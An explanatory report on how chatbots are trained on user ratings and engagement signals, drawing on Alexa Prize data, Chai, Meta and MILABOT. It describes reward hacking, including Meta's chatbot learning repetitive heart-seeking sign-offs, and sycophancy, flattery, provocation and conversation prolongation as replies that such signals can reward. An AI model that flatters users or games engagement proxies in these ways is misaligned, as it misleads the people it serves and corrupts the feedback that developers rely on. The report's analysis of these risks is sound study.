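# What dialogue agents learn when trained on end-of-conversation user satisfaction ratings

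## How a chatbot is trained on its users' ratings

A dialogue agent, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in text or speech. Most current ones run on a large language model, which is first trained to continue text using a huge collection of writing, then trained further to shape how it replies. Some of this further training uses signals from the chatbot's own users, including the stars they give when a conversation ends, the hearts and thumbs they attach to single replies, how long they keep talking, and whether they come back the next day. Developers use these signals as stand-ins for satisfaction. Training then pushes the chatbot towards replies that raise the signals, whether or not the conversation improves.

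### From first message to four stars

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that she has painted her kitchen dark green and it looks gloomier than she hoped. The chatbot asks how the room is lit. She answers that it has one ceiling bulb and a north-facing window. The chatbot suggests trying warm lamps under the cupboards before she gives up on the paint. She thanks it and says goodbye, and it wishes her luck. Each message is a *turn*, so the conversation has six turns, three of them Ana's. Ana then sees a screen for rating the conversation from one to five stars, and she gives it four.

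Ana's score is an *end-of-conversation rating*, a single number for the whole conversation. A developer who trains on it treats it as a *reward*, the number that training is meant to make as large as possible. Training changes the *policy*, the rule by which the chatbot chooses its next reply given everything said so far. In a modern chatbot the policy is the language model itself, which chooses replies by probability, so it could have answered her first message in thousands of ways, some more likely than others.

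Ana gave four stars after three replies. The record doesn't show which of them affected the score, or whether she held back the fifth star because of the advice or for a reason unrelated to the conversation. Engineers call the problem of dividing the score among the replies *credit assignment*.

Training also needs scores for replies that no user has ever seen. For this, developers build a *reward model*, a second model that takes in the conversation so far plus a candidate reply and predicts the reward that the reply would earn. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wrote theirs as a probability:

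$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the chatbot's $i$-th reply, $u_{1:i}$ are the user's messages up to that point, and $r_{1:i-1}$ are the chatbot's earlier replies. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the reply counted as a success and 0 if it did not. The developer decides what counts as a success, such as a high star rating, a heart, or another message from the user. This choice doesn't change the formula, but it may change the resulting chatbot.

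There are two common ways to use a reward model. Go back to Ana's first message and suppose the policy drafts four replies, which the reward model scores as follows (the numbers are invented):

- a question about how the room is lit: 0.41
- a compliment on her bold choice and her eye for colour: 0.52
- a remark that dark green kitchens are for people who don't cook: 0.38
- a teaser that nearly everyone makes one mistake with dark paint, and can she guess it: 0.47

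Under *best-of-N selection*, the chatbot generates N candidates and sends the one that the reward model scores highest, so Ana gets the compliment. Irvine and colleagues mostly used N = 4, because doubling the number of candidates doubles the computation needed for the conversation. The method does not change the policy, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the chatbot behaves as it did before if the reward model is removed.

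*Reinforcement learning* alters the policy itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop in plain terms: give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them with the reward signals, then adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less so. After enough rounds the compliment comes out on the first try. Developers usually hold the process back with a penalty, which Lambert gives as

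$$r = r_\theta - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score and the second term measures how far the new policy's choice of words has drifted from that of the model it started as. With a small $\lambda$, training can chase the score almost anywhere. A large one keeps the chatbot close to its old self.

Before releasing the new version, the developer will want to try it on real people in an *A/B test*, which assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. Irvine and colleagues measured return visits in groups of at least 10,000 new users each, while OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the test measures only what the developer chose to count. A company that trains on hearts and then tests on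 hearts can confirm that users now give more hearts, but it can't learn what happened in Ana's kitchen.

### Four different signals

Ana's stars are one of four kinds of signal that developers collect.

| Signal | Who gives it | When | About what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-of-conversation rating | Users who answer when asked | Once, after the conversation | The whole conversation |
| Approval button (heart, thumbs-up, thumbs-down) | The few users who press it | During the conversation | One reply |
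| Continued conversation | Every user, mostly without meaning to | At every turn | Whether a reply drew another message |
| Return visits | Every user, by coming back or staying away | Days or weeks later | The chatbot as a whole |

Only the first row is strictly an end-of-conversation rating. Most of the evidence about how training on users' signals affects a chatbot comes from the other three rows, and a result for one row may not hold for another. Some star ratings apply to single replies rather than whole conversations. Chai, the company behind the work of Irvine and colleagues, asks its users to give one to four stars to about 5% of replies, so its ratings belong in the second row.

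The signals differ in how much data they yield and how much each piece of data reveals. A heart clearly shows approval of a particular reply, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Meta's chatbot put one on only roughly 0.1% of its messages. Continued conversation provides a label for every reply, though a user may also stop for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Return visits are closest to what a business wants but hardest to trace to anything the chatbot wrote, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are difficult to model. End-of-conversation ratings were optional in the competition that supplies most of them, and only some users gave one, according to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020). Users who left in irritation may well be missing from the data.

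### Users and paid raters

The better-known way to train a chatbot on human opinion uses hired raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The team hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them rank alternative outputs for the same prompt. It trained a reward model on rankings for some 33,000 prompts, then used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

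A paid rater in this set-up compares replies side by side and follows detailed instructions, whereas Ana saw one reply at a time and had no instructions. She was also judging advice about her own kitchen, which may matter more than the other differences. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is *sycophancy*, meaning praise, agreement or validation that pleases the user but that the facts or the user's interests do not support. A stranger has no reason to be pleased by a reply that says Ana has an eye for colour. With users' ratings, the person who wrote the prompt always judges the replies, a feature that *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) singles out as unusual in its own data.

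Developers want feedback from users partly because it saves money. According to Lambert, getting the most out of paid raters can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and a typical contract delivers its data in weekly batches over six weeks. Users' feedback is free to the developer and keeps arriving. The dataset that Irvine and colleagues drew from Chai's users holds 50 million partial conversations, each with a record of how many more messages the user sent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that satisfied users are good for business and that their feedback could let a chatbot adapt to each person.

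The best argument for training on users' ratings is that expert raters following a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Han and colleagues base their case for user feedback on this concern. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

Users are the right people to ask, but their ratings can still be wrong, for reasons Williams and colleagues list. Users may reward a reply for agreeing with them. They rate it now, while the harm from bad advice may come later. And they often cannot see what the chatbot did, such as whether a booking it reported actually went through. Paid raters can make some of the same errors, and Lambert notes that RLHF can also encourage sycophancy when its data favour a supportive tone over accuracy. Feedback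 from users and paid raters therefore differs in degree, and developers often combine the two. Han and colleagues kept reward models built on expert judgments of helpfulness and safety alongside the one built on hearts.

### Proxies and reward hacking

Suppose a garage owner wants cars repaired properly but can't inspect every job, so she pays her mechanics a bonus for each five-star review. The mechanics discover that customers love a washed car and a chocolate on the dashboard. Reviews go up, but the brakes are no better than before, because customers rate what they can see, and they can't see the brake pads.

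The reviews in this story are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what one wants. The washing and the chocolates are *reward hacking*: they raise the reward without serving the purpose the owner chose it for. This can happen even if every mechanic is honest, because the bonus depends on the reviews and people repeat what earns them money.

A chatbot can learn behavior that raises its ratings without intending to, because training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Han and colleagues report that Meta's users often gave a heart to close a conversation on a warm note. The reward model correctly learned this pattern, and when the team trained the chatbot too hard on predicted hearts, the chatbot began to produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

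Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. In over-optimisation, the model keeps getting better at the proxy, such as user ratings, even in new conversations, but the thing the developer cared about improves for a time and then declines. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not by itself solve this problem.

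### The Alexa Prize and the companion apps

The largest public source of end-of-conversation ratings is the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams that Amazon announced in September 2016. The teams built "socialbots", chatbots for open-ended talk about topics such as films, sport and news, which people reached through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first year. Anyone who said "Alexa, let's chat" got one of the competing socialbots at random, without learning which team had built it. They could stop at any time and were then asked for a spoken rating. Users talked to the socialbots for more than 40,000 hours between May and November 2017. The ratings affected the contest well before anyone trained a model on them. In the early phase, Amazon sent more traffic to the better-rated socialbots, and in 2018 the ratings decided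 two of the places in the final, according to *Introduction to Alexa Prize 2018 Proceedings* (Hakkani-Tür, 2018).

To win the grand prize, a socialbot needed a score of 4.0 out of 5 from a panel of judges, who also had to find at least two-thirds of their conversations coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. Amazon Science reported that no team managed this in the fifth contest, in 2023. Large language models became prominent in the contest that year, according to Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023) in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*. Many earlier socialbots combined separate modules that each proposed a reply, and a manager program ranked the proposals. Amazon's university contest has since become the Nova AI Challenge, which focused on secure AI-assisted programming in its first year, according to CTU (2025), the Czech university whose team had entered every socialbot round. Amazon's *Call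 for Proposals* for the following year asked for software agents. The Alexa Prize evidence is therefore ageing and no longer growing, and it comes mostly from chatbots much weaker than today's. The Alexa Prize's design is still hard to match, because users did not pick their chatbot and did not know who had made it.

A companion app, by contrast, offers its chatbot as a friend, partner or fictional character, and people choose to return to it, sometimes for weeks. Chai is the best-documented example for this report's purposes. In 2023 Irvine and colleagues, most of them from the company, reported that it had millions of daily users. They write that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is engagement and entertainment, which they measure by *mean conversation length*, the average number of user messages per conversation, and *retention*, the share of new users still active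 after a set number of days. Training on users' behaviour raised both. An Alexa Prize team could hardly have studied retention, since a returning user would probably meet a different socialbot.

### Three suspicions

Critics suspect that these signals reward three kinds of reply, and each of the three drafts Ana did not need is an example of one. The jibe about people who don't cook is *provocation*, a controversial or hostile reply that draws a response. The compliment on her eye for colour, if the kitchen is a gloomy mess, is *flattery*, or sycophancy in the sense above. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because of sycophancy. The teaser about the one mistake is *prolongation*, which keeps the conversation going after the user would have ended it.

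There is no reason to expect every signal to reward all three. Continued conversation seems the most likely to reward provocation, because an indignant message counts as much as a delighted one. Star ratings should discourage provocation, unless indignant users leave without rating. Signals that users give deliberately to show approval, such as a star or a heart, should reward flattery most.

What counts as prolonging a conversation depends heavily on the exact labelling rule. In one of the schemes that Irvine and colleagues tested, a reply counts as a success only if the user sends at least two more messages after it. In Ana's conversation, the question about the lighting would pass. The advice about the lamps would fail, even though it solved her problem, because she sent only one more message, to say thank you and goodbye. The chatbot's closing wish of good luck would also fail, although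 on Meta's chatbot that is the reply that might have earned a heart.

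## What users' ratings measure and what raised them in competitions

According to Amazon's accounts, the rating question in three Alexa Prize contests was "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" The accounts are by Ram and colleagues for 2017; Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2018), in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, for 2018; and Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, for 2019–20.

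The teams reported the rating question in different words. At Heriot-Watt University, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) wrote in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* that Alexa asked users how much they would like to speak with the bot again. For Gunrock, the socialbot that won in 2018, *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) gives the question as "how likely would you talk to this social bot again". These are probably paraphrases, since even Amazon's *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* quotes the question once with the word "again" and once without it. Still, the first wording asks how users feel about having another conversation, while the second asks them to predict their own behaviour. None of the versions asks whether the chatbot was accurate, useful or kind, so a user who enjoyed the chat but didn't want another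 could truthfully give two stars.

### Who answered, and what the answers decided

Anyone who had just talked to a socialbot could rate it, and Amazon encouraged them to. According to Ram and colleagues, in 2017 Amazon used the closing message to ask users first to help university teams improve and then, during the semifinals, to help choose the finalists. Some users may have been more generous once they knew that students' places in the finals depended on the star ratings. Amazon had planned to accept only whole numbers, but so many users said things like "three and a half" that it added fractions.

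Ratings alone never filled the final. Amazon kept at least one place for a team of its own choosing:

| Contest | Socialbots at the start | Finalists chosen by users' ratings | Finalists chosen by Amazon | Average rating in the semifinals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 2.87 |
| 2018 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3.19 |
| 2019–20 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 3.47 |

In 2017 Amazon based its choice on the views of more than a thousand employees who had volunteered as judges, statistics about the conversations, and a review of the teams' technical papers. Hakkani-Tür lists the 2018 criteria as users' ratings, judges' ratings, the range and depth of topics, the accuracy and appropriateness of replies, and scientific merit. The 2020 wildcards went to Athena and Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal, according to Hakkani-Tür's *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*. The final used judges' ratings instead of the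 public's. In 2018 one person talked to the socialbot while three judges listened, and timing stopped once a majority of the judges had signalled that the conversation should end. The judges then gave one to five stars.

In 2017, Amazon randomly assigned its employee judges to unnamed socialbots, as it did the public, but asked them how coherent and engaging the conversation had been. Their average scores were 20% lower than the public's, yet the two groups' rankings of the 15 socialbots had a correlation of 0.93. The public's average was therefore a decent guide to which socialbot was better, at least by the standards of Amazon's staff.

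### The users who never answered

Shalyminov and colleagues report that users rated fewer than half of the conversations in the first contest, in 2017. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2020) describes a 2018 socialbot whose users rated "a large fraction" of their conversations, which may be a higher share.

Missing answers do no harm if the silent users would have given the same scores as the others. If they would not, the published average is wrong by an amount that nobody can read off the data. With $p$ for the share of users who rate, the average over everyone is

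$$\mu = p\,\mu_{\text{rated}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{silent}}$$

Suppose 45% of a chatbot's users rate it, with an average of 3.6, and the other 55% would have given an average of 3.0. The true average is then 0.45 × 3.6 + 0.55 × 3.0, or about 3.3. But the 3.0 is a guess, and the true average could be anywhere from 2.2, if all the users who didn't rate would have given one star, to 4.4, if they would all have given five.

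In the Heriot-Watt data, people who left early were apparently less likely to rate the conversation. The team had over 200,000 conversations with more than 5 million turns, and the half that users rated accounted for nearly 3 million of those turns. These rounded totals imply roughly 30 turns per rated conversation and 20 per unrated one. Some of the people who left early had started the chatbot by accident, which Shalyminov and colleagues note was often the case in conversations of under three turns. Others presumably left because they disliked the conversation, and their missing ratings would make the average too high.

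When a team compares two versions of a chatbot, this error cancels out if the same kinds of people skip the rating in both, but not if the change affects who rates. For example, if half of the users enjoy a new rude joke and the other half say "stop" and walk away without rating, the average may go up because it leaves out the people who disliked the joke.

Even among users who gave ratings, the average varied by group. *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, by Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, is the Amazon paper that analysed the 2017 ratings most closely. It reports an average of 3.0 across all users, 2.8 among users who had talked to the same socialbot at least twice, and 2.4 among a group of over 2,000 users whom Amazon had recruited to judge engagement. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that people give lower scores when they are looking for flaws. For the repeat users,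 a simpler explanation may be that a socialbot with limited material is less impressive the second time.

### How noisy a single rating is

Venkatesh and colleagues put the standard deviation of the 2017 ratings at 1.5 stars, which is a very large spread on a five-point scale. Whole-star ratings chosen uniformly at random would have a standard deviation of 1.41.

Ratings vary partly because users wanted different things. Venkatesh and colleagues write that some expected accurate answers, while others wanted a friendly presence that would listen. Ratings also vary because the bot does not always receive a clear message. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, examined 100 randomly chosen exchanges from Chirpy Cardinal and found that in 22 of them the gist of the user's latest message was unclear, because of speech recognition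 errors, slips of the tongue, ambiguity or background noise. Users may still mark the bot down for replying poorly to such messages.

Two other factors may affect ratings but are harder to confirm. When a family shares a smart speaker, the rating may come from a child. Topics associated with high ratings for Chirpy Cardinal included *Frozen 2*, Minecraft and Fortnite, which suggests some raters were young. Because users are asked for a rating right after the last reply, one bad turn at the end may also outweigh several good ones before it.

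Other people are poor at guessing from a conversation what rating its user gave it. In *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, annotators listened to 929 conversations and guessed each user's rating, but their guesses had a correlation of only 0.22 with the real ones. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) also found low agreement between experts and users, on 100 conversations from the 2020 contest. A model that Venkatesh and colleagues trained on 60,000 rated conversations did a little better than the annotators, with a correlation of 0.35, though on different data.

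These figures seem inconsistent with the 0.93 between employees and the public, which *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) lists alongside several reports of poor agreement between groups of raters. Averaging explains much of the difference. The 0.93 comes from comparing averages over thousands of conversations per socialbot, so the effects of personal taste and bad microphones mostly cancel out. The 0.22 comes from comparing single conversations, where those effects remain. A contest organiser can tolerate this noise when ranking 15 socialbots, but it is a much worse problem for a developer who uses each rating as the label for one conversation.

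Star ratings can also miss users' preferences. In five small studies, Venkatesh and colleagues asked each participant to rate three socialbots. Participants often gave more than one bot the same score even though they had a clear order of preference. Asking for the preference directly avoids this problem, and it also removes the effect of some people rating more generously than others. Public contests have since moved toward this method. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, visitors write a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These votes have replaced the Alexa Prize as a public ranking, but they mostly concern typed requests to an assistant rather than the spoken small talk that the Alexa Prize tested.

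### How many ratings a comparison needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new opening line improves its chatbot. It sends half of its users to each version and collects 200 ratings for each. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin of error on each average is

$$1.96 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.21 \text{ stars}$$

In the 2019–20 contest, Chirpy Cardinal finished within 0.1 stars of the highest-rated socialbots, so an improvement of 0.1 would be worth having. The standard formula for the number of ratings per version is

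$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the difference the team hopes to detect. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate: if the versions are equally good, the team will wrongly see a difference in 5% of such tests. The 0.84 sets the power: if the difference is real and exactly 0.1, the team will detect it in 80% of them. Putting in 1.5 and 0.1 gives about 3,530 ratings per version. If the ratings spread slightly less, with a standard deviation of 1.44, the answer is about 3,250.

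If fewer than half of users rate, collecting 3,530 ratings per version takes more than 7,000 conversations for each, or over 14,000 in all. Chirpy Cardinal had about 1,000 conversations a day in the fourth contest. At the 2017 response rate, its team would have needed all its traffic for at least two weeks to test one opening line. With only 200 ratings per version, the smallest difference the team could detect at the same power is about 0.42 stars, which is more than the typical semifinal rating rose between 2018 and 2020. Small tests can therefore detect very large gains or losses, but finding that a change "made no difference to ratings" after a few hundred ratings is very weak evidence that it had no effect.

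The calculation also assumes that both versions run at the same time. Comparing this month's average with last month's is riskier, because users and their expectations change. Amazon dealt with this by continuing to run the previous winner, with refreshed data, for a small share of users. In a week of conversations after the 2020 contest closed, the five finalists averaged between 3.56 and 3.73 stars, against 3.56 for the 2018 winner, according to Gabriel and colleagues. The best finalist was thus 0.17 stars ahead of it, whereas the semifinal average had risen by 0.28 stars between the two contests.

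### Length and ratings

Longer conversations went with higher ratings when Amazon compared whole socialbots. Venkatesh and colleagues calculated several measures for each socialbot in the 2017 contest and correlated them with its average rating:

| Measure for each socialbot | Correlation with its average user rating |
| --- | --- |
| Share of incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate replies | −0.88 |
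| Median length of conversation, in time | 0.81 |
| Average number of turns in a row on one topic | 0.73 |
| How often topics came up | 0.37 (not significant) |
| Evenness of coverage across subject areas | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Number of different topic words | 0.07 (not significant) |

The link between a conversation's length and its rating nearly disappears within a single socialbot. Shalyminov and colleagues compared conversations with their own entry, Alana, and found a correlation of 0.11 between length and rating. In a linear model, length would therefore account for about 1% of the variation in ratings.

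Both results can be true. If one socialbot is better than another, people stay longer with it and rate it higher, so the averages rise together. Among the better socialbot's users, how long each person stays depends largely on outside circumstances, such as whether dinner is ready, which have little to do with the rating. The 0.81 correlation suggests that quality produces both long conversations and high ratings, but it gives no reason to think that a chatbot could raise its ratings by making people stay.

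Shalyminov and colleagues, by contrast, proposed length as a substitute for ratings when training a chatbot, because length had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of turns in which users said something approving, such as "that was interesting". But users have more turns in which to say anything in a long conversation, and negative remarks also rose with length, with a correlation of 0.49. Ratings had a correlation of only 0.11 with approving remarks, so the two probably don't measure the same thing.

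*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) reports that the socialbot Chirpy Cardinal had an average rating of 3.6 out of 5 and a median conversation of 2 minutes 16 seconds, with one conversation in ten lasting over 12 minutes. Its ratings followed yet another pattern, rising with the number of turns up to a point and then falling. The team attributes the fall to the socialbot running out of material and the novelty wearing off. If so, the longest conversations had become worse by the time users rated them, and a signal based on length would have missed the decline.

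Some teams deliberately tried to raise both ratings and conversation length. Khatri and colleagues describe two jumps in the average number of turns in 2017, one at the end of the semifinals and one in late September. Both came when teams added games and quizzes for this purpose. Amazon told them to remove the games and banned such techniques in 2018. No model had been trained to do this; the students chose techniques that kept people answering because of how Amazon scored them. Khatri and colleagues do not say how much the quizzes changed the ratings, and some users may have enjoyed them, so the episode is better evidence about the incentive than about harm to users.

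### Topics, initiative and complaints

Ratings also varied by topic. After the 2017 semifinals, conversations about science and technology averaged 3.60 and those about films and television 3.48, while Ram and colleagues found the lowest averages for the arts (2.14) and shopping (2.63). Khatri and colleagues observed that socialbots were strong on certain topics, such as films, and steered users towards them. A low average may therefore only show that no team had written much for a topic, rather than that people dislike talking about it. Steering users also carried a risk, since quick jumps to unrelated topics were associated with lower ratings.

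Paranjape and colleagues estimated how each of the 100 most common subjects in Chirpy Cardinal's conversations related to the rating. Fifteen had a significant positive relation, including cats, dogs, pizza and ice cream. Chance alone should produce two or three positive results in 100 such tests at the 5% level, so most of the 15 are probably real, though no one can say which. Conversations that touched on at least one obscure subject had an average rating of 3.88, against 3.64 for the rest. Length may again explain the difference, because a longer conversation has more chances to reach an obscure subject.

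Chirpy Cardinal's designers wanted users to lead the conversation as much as possible, but ratings were generally lower when users gave commands or asked open questions, and higher when they answered yes or gave short acknowledgements. Paranjape and colleagues doubt that this means people prefer to be led. They suggest that users take over when they are bored or annoyed, so a command is a sign that the conversation has already gone wrong. Similarly, the parts of the socialbot that handled complaints and insults had some of the most negative associations with ratings, but removing them would not have made users happier. A reward model trained on such data learns only the associations, so it might well give higher scores to replies that leave the user nothing to do but agree.

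Complaints are also rarer than errors. See and Manning sampled 100 replies that Chirpy Cardinal generated with a language model and found an error in 53 of them. Users immediately expressed dissatisfaction in only 8 of those 53 cases. Some instead patiently explained things to the bot, such as what cleaning a room involves. Users tolerated repetition least of all the errors. When a socialbot failed to deal with a complaint, users were more likely to criticise it, swear at it or leave after its next error. The final rating may reflect many small failures that the user never mentioned. Chatbots have improved a great deal since, but dissatisfaction is still hard to detect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tested text chats in which users themselves reported when they were dissatisfied, and could detect this from their next message only "to some extent".

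Chirpy Cardinal's users were divided over personal conversation. Some shared their feelings freely, while others responded to "What are you up to today?" by asking whether the socialbot was spying on them. See and Manning found that privacy objections were most common when it asked about emotions or living situations. Users were happier to discuss hobbies than weekend plans, and happier to discuss pets or siblings than partners or parents.

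Users seemed to respond better when the socialbot disclosed things about itself. In a later paper with the same main title, *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, Chi, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) describe a module in which Chirpy Cardinal mused about aliens and its own sense of purpose, and report that it was associated with high ratings. But the module appeared only after 30 turns. Users who reached it had already chosen to stay far longer than most, so the module may have had little to do with their high ratings.

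### What teams learned by changing the chatbot

The last two sections only compare conversations that differed in many ways at once. Teams less often changed the chatbot and compared the results, and many of those tests measured an outcome other than ratings.

The Alana team did use ratings in one test, removing its modules one at a time and tracking the average rating. Khatri and colleagues report that removing ELIZA mattered most. The module was named after a 1960s chatbot, and programs of that kind work largely by turning the user's own phrases into questions. If the result is sound, users valued a simple sign of attention more than the modules that supplied news or facts. After the first contest, Ram and colleagues had similarly written that work on the conversational experience took the least effort and brought the highest gains.

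The team behind Iris, another 2018 entry, studied whether suggesting topics to suit each user would raise ratings:

| | New users | Returning users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With personalised suggestions | 3.22 (2,161 users) | 4.02 (360 users) |
| Without them | 3.65 (178 users) | 2.80 (52 users) |

The rise of 1.22 stars among returning users is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 52 people in the smaller group. But new users gave ratings 0.43 stars lower with the feature, and with this many users that is also hard to attribute to chance. Perhaps suggestions annoy people whom the socialbot doesn't yet know, but it is just as likely that the groups differed in some other way, such as the weeks in which they used Iris. Khatri and colleagues call it a small-scale study and do not say that Iris assigned users at random, so the table is weak evidence for personalisation.

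Chirpy Cardinal's team ran the clearest tests, by splitting its live traffic between different ways of replying. Socialbots tend to end nearly every turn with a question, because users otherwise don't know what to say next, but See and Manning note that constant questions tire people. Paranjape and colleagues tested three ways of getting a user to bring up a new subject. A plain question succeeded on 26% of turns, a plain statement, such as a remark about loving Mexico's beaches, on 27%, and a statement followed by a question on 33%. The statement gives the user an example and a moment's rest. These percentages measure how often users gave the socialbot something new to talk about, which is useful to the designer but may not be what users care about.

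Questions may also explain why Chirpy Cardinal's ratings rose with the average length of the user's messages only up to about 12 characters and then fell. By contrast, Paranjape and colleagues report that in ConvAI2, a text-based contest for chatbots with assigned personalities, people who wrote longer messages gave higher ratings. Chirpy Cardinal asked many questions that invite a one-word answer, and it often misunderstood anything longer, so it worked worst for talkative users.

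In another test, relevant to flattery, the socialbot followed one of three policies when a user liked or disliked something harmless, such as cats or working from home. It always agreed, asked for the user's reason and then disagreed, or disagreed at first and then switched to agreeing after the user gave a reason. Afterwards it asked whether the user would like to go on sharing opinions. Under each of the first two policies, 58.7% said yes, with a margin of error of about 1 point. Under the third, 52.7% did, with a margin of about 3.5 points. So constant agreement did no better than asking for a reason and then disagreeing, and giving in did worse than either. However, the topics were deliberately trivial, and the socialbot always agreed with the user about a second, related subject before moving on. People may react quite differently to disagreement about their marriage or their business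 plan.

The last set of tests dealt with abuse. Paranjape and colleagues measured how often a user who had said something offensive did so again in the same conversation:

| Reply to the offensive remark | Share of users who offended again |
| --- | --- |
| Avoid the subject, use the user's name, change topic | 35% |
| Avoid the subject and use the user's name | 39% |
| Show empathy, then change topic | 46% |
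| Ask why the user said it | 52% |
| Avoid the subject | 55% |
| Confront the user, then change topic | 57% |
| Avoid the subject, then change topic | 58% |
| Ask why the user said it, and use the user's name | 64% |

The margins of error run from 4 to 7 points, so the order in the middle of the table means little, but the gap between top and bottom is large. Addressing users by name calmed them when the socialbot then changed the subject, but provoked them when it demanded an explanation, possibly because they felt a need to defend themselves. Asking why also prolonged the offensive exchange, which would have improved its score on a measure of conversation length. The team instead chose a response based on how often users repeated the offence. In the next contest, Chirpy Cardinal answered abuse with a calming statement and the user's name, then changed the subject.

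## Training replies on one score for the whole conversation

Chirpy Cardinal's designers tried different ways of replying and kept the one that worked best. Three years earlier, in the 2017 Alexa Prize, a team at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms had instead used a learning algorithm, which adjusted how the chatbot chose its replies based on the star ratings users gave at the end of each conversation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2017) describes this socialbot, MILABOT, which remains the most direct test of what a chatbot learns from such ratings.

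### Dividing the score

Suppose a chatbot sends ten replies and the user gives the conversation four stars. The simplest form of credit assignment is to give each reply a score of 4. Most of these scores will be wrong, but over many conversations the errors partly cancel, because good replies appear more often in conversations with high ratings. A developer can also divide the 4 by ten and give each reply 0.4. The scores then add up to the user's rating, but this still assumes that every reply contributed equally. To do better, the developer needs evidence about which replies mattered, such as how the user reacted to each one.

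The errors cancel out only with a lot of data. If testing one opening line takes thousands of ratings, so does estimating how much a single reply affects the score. The Montreal team had only a few thousand rated conversations, so it could hope to learn which kinds of reply users liked, but not much about any single reply.

### How MILABOT chose a reply

MILABOT had 22 components that could each propose a reply. Some filled in templates, while others retrieved sentences from Reddit, film subtitles or readers' comments on *Washington Post* articles. When one user mentioned having two rabbits, the proposals included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", a fact about what male rabbits are called, "OK, but can you elaborate a bit?" and "bye doggie". A few questions, such as what the chatbot's name was, had fixed answers. For other messages, a neural network scored the proposals using 1,458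 features of the reply and the conversation so far.

This scoring network was the policy, so training could change which components MILABOT relied on but could not make it produce a reply that no component had proposed. The team trained the network in five ways.

The first method used 199,678 labels from crowdworkers, who were paid online to read part of a conversation and score four possible replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The workers tended to overrate bland replies that would fit almost anywhere, so the team lowered many of those labels before training. Even then, workers had rated about 46% of the trained network's chosen replies poor or very poor, partly because the components often produced no good options. The other four methods all started from this network.

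For the second method, the team used 4,340 conversations rated by users to build a reward model. It predicted the final rating from 23 features, such as the length of the reply and whether the user's last message suggested confusion. The target for each reply was the rating of its whole conversation. On conversations not used for training, the predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the real ratings. Their mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always guessing the average. The team then adjusted the scoring network to match these predictions, which carried very little information about what users wanted.

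### Learning directly from the stars

The third method trained on the stars themselves. It used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that makes a choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The Montreal version was "off-policy", which means that it learned from recorded conversations held by an earlier version of the chatbot. For a reply $a_t$ to the conversation so far, $h_t$, the update is

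$$\Delta\theta \propto c_t\, r_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the current policy would choose this reply. The term with $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the reply more likely. The reward $r_t$ sets how far to go in that direction, and $c_t$ corrects for the fact that an older policy chose the reply:

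$$c_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

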